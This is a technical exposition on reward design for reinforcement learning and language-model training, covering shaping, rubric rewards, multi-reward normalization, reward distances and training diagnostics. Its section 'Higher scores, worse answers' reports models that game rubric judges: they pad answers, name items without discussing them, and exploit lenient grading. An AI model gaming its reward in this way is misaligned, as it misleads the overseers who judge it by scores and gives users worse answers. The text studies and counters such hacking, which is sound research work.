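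Grześ's rule about terminal potentials applies here too. If the scorer's last estimate stays in the total, a wrong answer rated 0.9 gets 0.6 for progress, while a correct answer rated 0.2 gets −0.1. Setting the final potential to 0 gives both answers a progress total of −0.3. The program can instead replace the last estimate with the checker's verdict, so correct answers get 0.7 and wrong ones −0.3. This replacement only gives more weight to the task reward. If developers retrain the scorer during training, they need the same precautions as for any other changing potential.

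*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), the best-known work on this idea, measures progress by the chance of success of a second model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point. Using the trained model's own chance of success would add nothing, because the usual training algorithms already compare each action with that model's average result from the same point.

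The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A prover that can solve the problem from anywhere sees no difference between a good step and a useless one, and a prover that always fails sees none either. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the model K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.2:

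| Attempts K | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The step's value is much clearer with four attempts, but almost completely hidden with 64. Setlur and colleagues also found that a prover weaker than the model could help, as long as it could distinguish the model's good steps from its bad ones.

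They trained scorers to predict this progress and tested them with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Training with these scorers needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training with outcome rewards alone, and final accuracy was more than 6% higher. Earlier automatic step scorers had improved on outcome scorers by only 1–2%.

However, their update doesn't have the shaping theorem's guarantee. It credits each step with the model's own chance of success plus α times that step's progress, but leaves out the later progress that would cancel this bonus. Suppose the model always succeeds by a hard route and succeeds 90% of the time by an easy one. The prover can't complete the hard route, so the step toward it has a progress of −0.3, while the step toward the easy route has +0.3. With α = 0.5, the hard route gets 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 and the easy one gets 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05, so the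 update favors the worse route. Setlur and colleagues address this by requiring a good prover's judgment of steps to correlate with the model's own chances of success.

### Spreading a final score over the tokens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's preferences gives one score to each finished answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing this score among the answer's tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal calculation. Each token receives a share in proportion to its weight. A reward model built on a transformer already calculates these weights, so the method needs no step labels or second scorer.

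If an answer scores 0.8 and its three tokens have attention weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the tokens receive rewards of 0.08, 0.48 and 0.24, which still add up to 0.8. As long as the weights add up to 1 and there is no discounting, every answer keeps its original return, so each policy's expected return and the best policy stay the same. With γ = 0.9, the original return would be 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648, but the redistributed return would be about 0.706 because some of the reward comes earlier. The size of this change depends on the attention weights, so redistributing the reward can change which answer is best.

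Even without discounting, a learner can come to prefer a worse answer if it credits each token only with the rewards from that point on. Suppose the answer "A B" scores 1 and all the attention falls on A, while "A C" scores 0.5 and all the attention falls on C. After writing A, the learner receives 0 for B and 0.5 for C, so it learns to write C. The rewards in each answer still add up to its score, but the reward for A depends on which token follows, and the learner leaves that reward out when it chooses between B and C.

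A program can avoid this error by scoring the text after each token and using the change in score as that token's reward, because each reward then depends only on the text so far. But a reward model trained only on finished answers may score unfinished ones inaccurately. Giving every token the answer's total reward, as GRPO does, also avoids the error, but then redistributing the reward has no effect.

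### Turning a rubric into a reward

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no checker for the final answer. A common solution is a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model, the judge, applies to each answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of turning the results into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion cⱼ as met (1) or not met (0), and the program calculates a weighted average:

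R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq to avoid overcorrection. The table applies the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training to two invented answers. Answer A explains that the patient should get only part of the calculated amount at first, but doesn't give a dose. Answer B gives the right dose and the reasons for it, but omits other details.

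| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why to give only part at first | 0.7 | met | met |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | met | met |
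| Reward | | 4.3/5.3 ≈ 0.81 | 3.6/5.3 ≈ 0.68 |

Answer A earns more, although it doesn't answer the question.

Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, usually from reference answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. Compared with training on a judge's overall score without a rubric, the implicit version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It had only a small advantage over training with a judge that compared each answer with the reference, so much of the gain may have come from the reference answers.

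GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation on HealthBench, so a model that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well on the test too. The multiple-choice results are less vulnerable to this problem. Weighting the rubric items by importance didn't help. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a model trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with the full rubric.

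Criteria can also provide step rewards. *FaithMed* (2026) trains a medical model that searches for evidence, and a judge scores each step only on the criteria that apply to it. For example, the judge scores a search on how well the model acquires evidence, and the next step on how well the model appraises and applies that evidence. The method then compares each step with others taken in similar situations.

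### Higher scores, worse answers

Later studies found that models can score higher on a rubric while their answers get worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated two causes: errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric.

To measure the training judge's errors, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% during science training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The training judges tended to give credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or merely touched on the right topic.

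Even with the stronger judge, the answers got worse. On medical prompts, the panel preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's 78.4% of the time without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

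Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including specific content. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The evidence is correlational, and they ran each training configuration with only one random seed.

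*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that adding up the criteria causes the problem. It measures "coverage" with HealthBench's criteria for each prompt, and "appropriateness" with separate criteria on which physicians agreed. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

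The incentive to name relevant items without discussing them was measurable before training. Adding one such name to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The study's remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. In the bicarbonate example, the formula, the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the risk could form one group with a weight of 3.6, and the other three criteria a second group with a weight of 1.7. Answer A then earns 1.7/5.3 ≈ 0.32, while answer B still earns 0.68. ProRubric also adds a condition to each group that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The medical results for the 4B model, averaged over three runs, were:

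| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and shortening the answers recovered almost none. Gunjal and colleagues' implicit version, which uses one overall score, did as well as ProRubric. So how the scores are combined matters, but every rubric-trained model remained far below the untrained one.

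The remaining loss fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so extra material that is correct and relevant earns reward even if nobody needs it, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. In a comparison across domains, appropriateness under a weighted sum fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. All these scores come from a language model, not from clinicians.

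Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, was a strong alternative to ProRubric. Using answers released with the rubric dataset, it raised appropriateness to 66.3 and scored about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. But it reduced accuracy on a medical exam by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left accuracy almost unchanged. A designer with good example answers should therefore try imitation before building a rubric reward.

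Other proposals change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the criteria before training. Developers can also keep using a checker for any part of a task that has one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining checked answers for closed problems with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone.

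### Several rewards in one group

Developers often reward a model for several things at once, such as a correct answer, the right format and a reasonable length. The simplest method adds these rewards and applies GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that this method discards information.

Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two answers per group. If the first answer earns no reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4142. The advantages are again −0.7071 and 0.7071, so the model gets the same training signal for earning one reward as for earning both.

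GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −1.4142 and 1.4142 |

It then rescales the results across the whole training batch, so that the updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

Normalizing each reward separately also prevents the one with the widest range from dominating. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes this problem with summed rewards. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1.

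*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding rewards before normalizing them can give the same signal to answers with different combinations of rewards, and that normalizing each reward separately generally doesn't. Liu and colleagues mention an exception in which three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two normalized rewards are opposites and cancel.

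Normalizing each reward separately also changes how much each one counts. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0 on a hard goal and 0, 1, 1 and 0 on an easier one. The first three answers each total 1, but GDPO gives them advantages of about 0.63, 0.37 and 0.37 before the final rescaling. The answer that met the hard goal gets more credit, although the designer weighted both goals equally. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, and that conflicting goals can still interfere with each other.

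Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, math and programming. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools with GDPO, its average accuracy was 32.8% and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO makes reward totals of 0 and 2 give a stronger signal than totals of 0 and 1, but the model trained this way never learned the format.

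In math, the second goal was to keep answers within 4,000 tokens. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

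GDPO did better than GRPO here, but with the ordinary length reward, both left the model less accurate than before training. Accuracy fell because keeping answers short was easy and the model learned to do that first. Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference.

The last two rows use a rule similar to a reward machine's, in which one condition must hold before meeting another is rewarded, so a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. Only the combination of this rule and GDPO produced a model that was more accurate on AIME than the original, and it still cut the share of overlong answers from 85.6% to 12.3%.

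## Checking a structured reward before and after training

Adding up three rewards was enough to find the profitable loop in the generated machine for the robot arm. Checks like this need no training, so they should come first. They can show whether an added reward changes the task, but not how fast the agent will learn or whether its detectors work, so the designer also has to monitor training and test the finished policy.

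### Solving for the potential

To test whether a bonus is potential-based, the designer sets γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) equal to the bonus on every step, with Φ = 0 wherever an episode ends. This gives one linear equation per kind of step and one unknown per state, so the designer can solve for Φ from the bonuses alone.

Take the shaped coffee machine with γ = 0.9, where waiting without coffee earns a bonus of 0.09. The machine stays in u₀, so

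0.09 = 0.9Φ(u₀) − Φ(u₀) = −0.1Φ(u₀)

and Φ(u₀) = −0.9. Waiting with coffee earns 0.1, so Φ(u₁) = −1. These two bonuses fix the potential, and the other four test it:

| Step | Predicted bonus | Actual bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Deliver coffee | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

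They all match, so the bonuses can't change the best policy, however odd they look.

Now suppose the designer deletes the delivery bonus because a delivery already earns 1 from the task. The test fails on that row. The four-move delivery route then returns 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.9, the same as waiting forever or breaking a decoration on the first step. Every policy is now optimal, so the agent has no reason to deliver.

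The size of a mismatch can also be compared with the task reward. In the earlier grid with a bonus of 0.1 per step towards the goal, an agent next to the goal could step back and forth forever and earn bonuses with a discounted total of 4.97, which implies a potential of −4.97. Stepping into the goal earns a bonus of 0.1, which implies a potential of −0.1, so no potential fits both. The agent earns 4.87 more in bonuses by staying out of the goal than by entering it, which outweighs the task reward of 1.

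In a larger environment, the designer can record steps, fit Φ by least squares and look at the largest errors. These are more useful than the average error, because the mistake may affect only the last step of each episode. Even a perfect fit checks only the recorded steps, so the sample should include every way an episode can end. It should also contain the rewards the learner trains on. Bahrpeyma warns that normalizing the combined reward during training can change the balance between the task reward and the bonus.

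### Other changes that preserve the best policy

A bonus that fails this test may still be harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies in a given environment. Replacing R₁ with R₂ is such a change if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

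E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a was optimal under R₁. E is the average over the possible next states s′.

Ψ is the new optimal value function. Optimal actions achieve this value, and all other actions have lower values, by any amount. A designer could subtract 100 for every suboptimal move without changing the best policy, although this could completely reorder the suboptimal policies. But checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, so it is more useful for analyzing small examples than for testing a new reward.

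Three changes to a reward preserve the order of all policies: potential-based shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive constant, and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards order all policies in an environment the same way only if they differ by some combination of these three.

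Redistribution is safe only while the environment stays the same. Suppose one coffee machine works 80% of the time and another 60%, and getting coffee earns 1. We then change the reward at the first machine to 0.5 when it works and 2 when it doesn't. The average is still 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent still prefers that machine. If the machine wears out and works only half the time, the original reward averages 0.5 and the agent should switch to the second machine. But the altered reward averages 1.25, so the agent stays, and that average would rise to 2 if the machine broke completely.

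Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that is harmless in the first can produce any average reward in the second. Observing an expert's behavior in one environment can't rule out such changes, so a reward inferred in a simulator may be badly wrong on a real robot even if it reproduces the expert's behavior perfectly in the simulator. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

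### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer with a trusted reward can learn more by comparing a new reward with it directly than by training an agent on the new reward and watching it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The trained agent goes to A, so the reward looks right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

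Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work well either. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move between a storeroom and an office. The task reward is 1 for each trip from the storeroom to the office, and γ = 0.9. One alternative reward adds potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0 in the storeroom and 1 in the office. A second, faulty one gives 1 for every step that ends in the office, including staying there.

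| Step | Task reward | Shaped reward | Faulty reward | Standardized task or shaped reward | Standardized faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in storeroom | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | −0.5 |
| Storeroom to office | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| Office to storeroom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.5 |
| Stay in office | 0 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.225 | 0.5 |

The shaped reward differs from the task reward in three rows but has the same best policy, which is to keep going back and forth. Changing just one row, as the faulty reward does, makes it best to stay in the office.

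Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC, first removes any shaping by putting each reward into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and M is the average of m(s) over all states. For the trip from the storeroom to the office, m is 0.5 in the storeroom and 0 in the office, and M is 0.25, so the task reward of 1 becomes 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.275. The shaped reward of 1.9 also becomes 0.275.

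The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1. The shaped reward has a distance of 0 from the task reward. For the faulty reward, ρ is about 0.10 and the distance is about 0.67.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by optimizing the wrong reward is at most

16K × (size of the task reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

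where K is larger when the sampled steps poorly match the steps that optimal policies take. In the office example, K is 8 and the limit comes to more than 400, although no policy can earn more than about 5.3. A distance near 0 is therefore reassuring, but a moderate one doesn't reveal how much the agent would lose.

EPIC ignores the environment's transition probabilities so that it can be used across environments. As a result, it evaluates rewards on steps that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such steps because they were absent from its training data.

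*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the real transition probabilities instead. One of its standard forms is the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states, where V is the value of some fixed policy under R. The method then divides each reward's standard form by its size and measures the distance between the results. The averaging also removes redistribution, so the altered reward for the coffee machine would have a STARC distance of 0 from the original.

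A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large one guarantees that optimizing the wrong reward could lead to a large loss. EPIC lacks the second guarantee. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can provide it in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions have no effect and every policy gets the same reward. STARC is the better choice if the environment will stay the same, and EPIC if its dynamics may change.

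Neither distance can show that the trusted reward is right, and outside benchmarks there is usually no trusted reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since a larger group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. But rewards learned from the same flawed data could agree with each other and all be wrong.

### Why almost any imperfect reward can mislead

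A proxy is a reward that stands in for the task reward. Optimizing it is safe only if a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower task return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom and overlooks the kitchen is safe, as long as the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. It stops being safe once the robot can choose at random:

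| Policy | Task reward | Proxy without the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the whole house with probability 1/6, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The first policy has the higher return under the task reward, while the second has the higher return under the proxy. The same construction works in general because mixing the best policy with the worst can reach any point on the scale between them. Cleaning only the kitchen is a third of the way up the task's scale but at the bottom of the proxy's, so the task reward ranks it above a mixture a sixth of the way up and the proxy ranks it below. To avoid every such reversal, the proxy must put each policy at the same point on the scale as the task reward does, which means it ranks all policies identically. The only other safe proxy is a trivial one that gives every policy the same return.

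Skalse and colleagues prove this for the set of all stochastic policies. The result also holds for policies within any fixed distance of the proxy's optimum, so ruling out bad policies doesn't help. It holds for nearly deterministic policies too.

Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies helps, because there is then a non-trivial proxy that ranks policies differently from the task reward but never reverses a preference. It may still turn a preference into a tie or a tie into a preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the reverse order, or rank them all equal.

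A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so every task reward has safe proxies for that set of policies, but finding one is harder. If the kitchen is worth 2 and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, a proxy that gives 1 per clean room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is unsafe because it gives more reward for cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the kitchen.

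Correct potential-based shaping passes this strict test, because it ranks all policies as the task reward does. Rubric scores, learned step scores and rewards from faulty detectors generally fail it. But a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition counts policies the agent would never find. For instance, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter that its reward would undervalue doing so. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing handmade proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

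*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker one by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the task reward under a reference policy, and hacking occurs only if the proxy's optimal policy earns less task reward than the reference policy. A designer can turn this into a test by measuring the task return of an existing controller, or of the model before training, and rejecting any trained policy with a lower task return.

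The designer should repeat the test throughout training. In several cases that Skalse and colleagues describe, the task return first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

### Watching the components during training

If the reward has several components, the designer can also see which one goes wrong. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) adds a value prediction for each component to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. Each prediction is for the agent's current policy, so the designer can compare it with the return that component actually earned.

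In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The reward has separate components, including landing, crashing, fuel use, position, speed and angle. The agent landed successfully, but near the end of an episode its prediction for the landing reward went flat while the actual return kept changing. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in that time, so the agent couldn't tell how soon the reward would come. Adding the time since the craft stopped moving to the observations markedly improved the prediction.

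Another fault was visible without any comparison, because the network sometimes predicted a positive value for the crash component, which is never positive. MacGlashan and colleagues constrained the prediction's sign, which made the prediction easier to interpret but didn't improve the policy in this case.

To see which components drive the agent's choices, they measure influence. It is the change in the direction in which the agent would adjust its action if one component were removed:

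influence of component i = λ ‖ ∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a) ‖

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, Q₋ᵢ is the total value without component i, and λ is a step size. Because the total value is a weighted sum of the components, the difference is the slope of component i times its weight. Suppose three components have weighted values of 500, 20 and 5, with slopes of 0, 4 and 1. The first has no influence despite its large value, because the agent gets the 500 whatever it does. The other two have 80% and 20% of the total influence.

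This measure helped explain why an agent learning to walk over obstacles sometimes stood still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, because a random agent falls often and rarely walks. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, so the agent finished training on the original reward. With this change, the agent made significantly more progress early on.

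In Lunar Lander, the shaping components for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues interpreted this as possible over-reliance on shaping. The shaping theorem allows a sharper test. The expected return from a potential-based bonus is −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so its slope with respect to the action is 0. If the designer gives the bonus its own head, its influence should shrink towards 0 as the predictions improve. If its influence doesn't shrink, either the bonus isn't potential-based for the learner's γ or the predictions are still wrong.

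Predicting the components separately made learning harder at first. SAC reduces overestimation by training two value networks and using the lower prediction. Suppose one network predicts 5 and 1 for two components, and the other predicts 2 and 3. Taking the lower value for each component gives a total of 3, below the networks' own totals of 6 and 5. MacGlashan and colleagues instead used all the predictions from the network with the lower total. They also adjusted the updates so that learning one component interfered less with the others. With both changes, the method slightly outperformed SAC on average across eight environments, while the version with neither did significantly worse.

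The predictions apply only to the current policy, so they don't show what the agent would do after training with different weights. The influence measure also needs a Q-function, so it doesn't apply directly to methods such as GRPO that use only the rewards of sampled answers.

### Explaining a choice by its components

Component values can also explain a single decision, as Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019. Suppose breaking a decoration in the office carries a penalty with its own head, and the robot takes the longer of two routes:

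| Component | Short route | Long route | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.73 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| Broken decorations | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total | 0.43 | 0.48 | +0.05 |

The robot gives up 0.25 in delivery value to avoid an expected 0.30 in damage. If the designer thinks the short route is safe, they can check the damage prediction next. If the prediction is right, the designer may want to change the penalty.

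A value doesn't show when the reward is due. With γ = 0.9, a delivery value of 0.478 could mean a certain delivery on the eighth step or a 66% chance of one on the fourth. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) separates such cases by predicting the expected reward at each future step, for each component if there are several. The predictions stop after H steps, which omits at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) from the value if rewards lie between −1 and 1. For γ = 0.9, that limit is 1.2 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50, so a short horizon can leave out most of the value.

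These explanations are predictions and can be wrong. They are especially misleading if each head's values are computed as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that head. At the fruit junction, the explanation for waiting would then show an expected return of 0.9 from every head, which the agent never collects.

Ruggeri and colleagues note that people often prefer explanations that compare the chosen action with an alternative. But people may like an explanation that doesn't help them judge the agent more accurately. A designer can test whether explanations help by planting faults in some agents, showing the same episodes to two groups of people, giving only one group the explanations, and asking both groups which agents will fail in a new situation.

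### Testing the finished policy

The final score should be the task reward alone. If a detector produces the task reward, someone has to check a sample of the rewarded episodes independently, because false events raise both the training reward and the final score.

The comparison needs a baseline that trains without the added structure but has the same observations and the same amount of tuning. On the coffee task, for example, the baseline agent must also observe whether it has coffee. Unequal tuning can produce a large apparent gain even when the structure doesn't help. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 50 settings will look about 11 points better than average even if the settings make no difference. The designer should therefore rerun the chosen settings with new seeds.

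Removing components one at a time helps show which ones the agent needs, but it can miss components that substitute for each other. Suppose an agent trained with both counterfactual experience and shaping succeeds 90% of the time, and 88% of the time when either one is removed. Each looks unnecessary, but if the agent succeeds only 40% of the time when both are removed, the designer can drop either one but not both.

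In a review from August 2026, Bahrpeyma proposes nine reporting criteria for shaping rewards that change during training. They include the task return throughout training, the number of seeds and the spread between them, and the details of the implementation that could break a guarantee. Four of the others are extra runs:

| Run | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Without shaping | Whether shaping helps at all |
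| With the best fixed potential | Whether the potential has to change |
| With the changing potential frozen | Whether the changes help, or only the information in the potential |
| With a deliberately misleading potential | Whether the method tolerates bad guidance |

Bahrpeyma did not check published studies against these criteria, so the review provides no figures on how many meet them. Bahrpeyma found no benchmark that combines naturally sparse rewards, adjustable quality of guidance, changing targets and long tasks with many parts. Researchers sometimes create a sparse task by deleting the frequent rewards from an existing one. The environment may still have a smooth structure that a learned potential can exploit, so success there may not carry over to a naturally sparse task.

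Good results also can't show that a theoretical guarantee holds. Other researchers adopted Harutyunyan and colleagues' advice method before Behboudian and colleagues found an error in its guarantee. The designer has to check that the code meets the proof's conditions.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises but task return doesn't | The bonus isn't potential-based, or the proxy is wrong | Solve for Φ on recorded steps. If it fits, inspect the highest-scoring episodes. |
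| The agent ends episodes early or avoids ending them | A nonzero terminal potential, or a step reward that makes ending too attractive or too costly | Calculate the total return for each way an episode can end |
| The agent waits although it could earn a reward | Each head takes its own maximum, or a failure penalty dominates | Recompute the values with one shared next action, then measure the penalty's influence |
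| A component's prediction stays flat while its return changes | The observations lack a stage or a time | Add the missing fact and compare the predictions again |
| A component's prediction has an impossible sign | An error in the value network | Constrain the sign and see whether the policy changes |
| A shaping component keeps its influence late in training | The bonus isn't potential-based, or its predictions are inaccurate | Compare the component's predicted value with −Φ |
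| The machine reports success but an observer sees none | A false event | Label a sample of rewarded episodes by hand |
| The policy works in the simulator but not on the robot | The reward suits only the simulator's dynamics, or the detector fails on real images | Compare rewards on steps from the robot, then check the detector separately |
| Removing a piece of structure changes nothing | The piece has no effect, or another piece does the same job | Remove both |
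| The gain disappears with new seeds | The designer selected a lucky run | Repeat the method and the baseline with equal tuning and new seeds |
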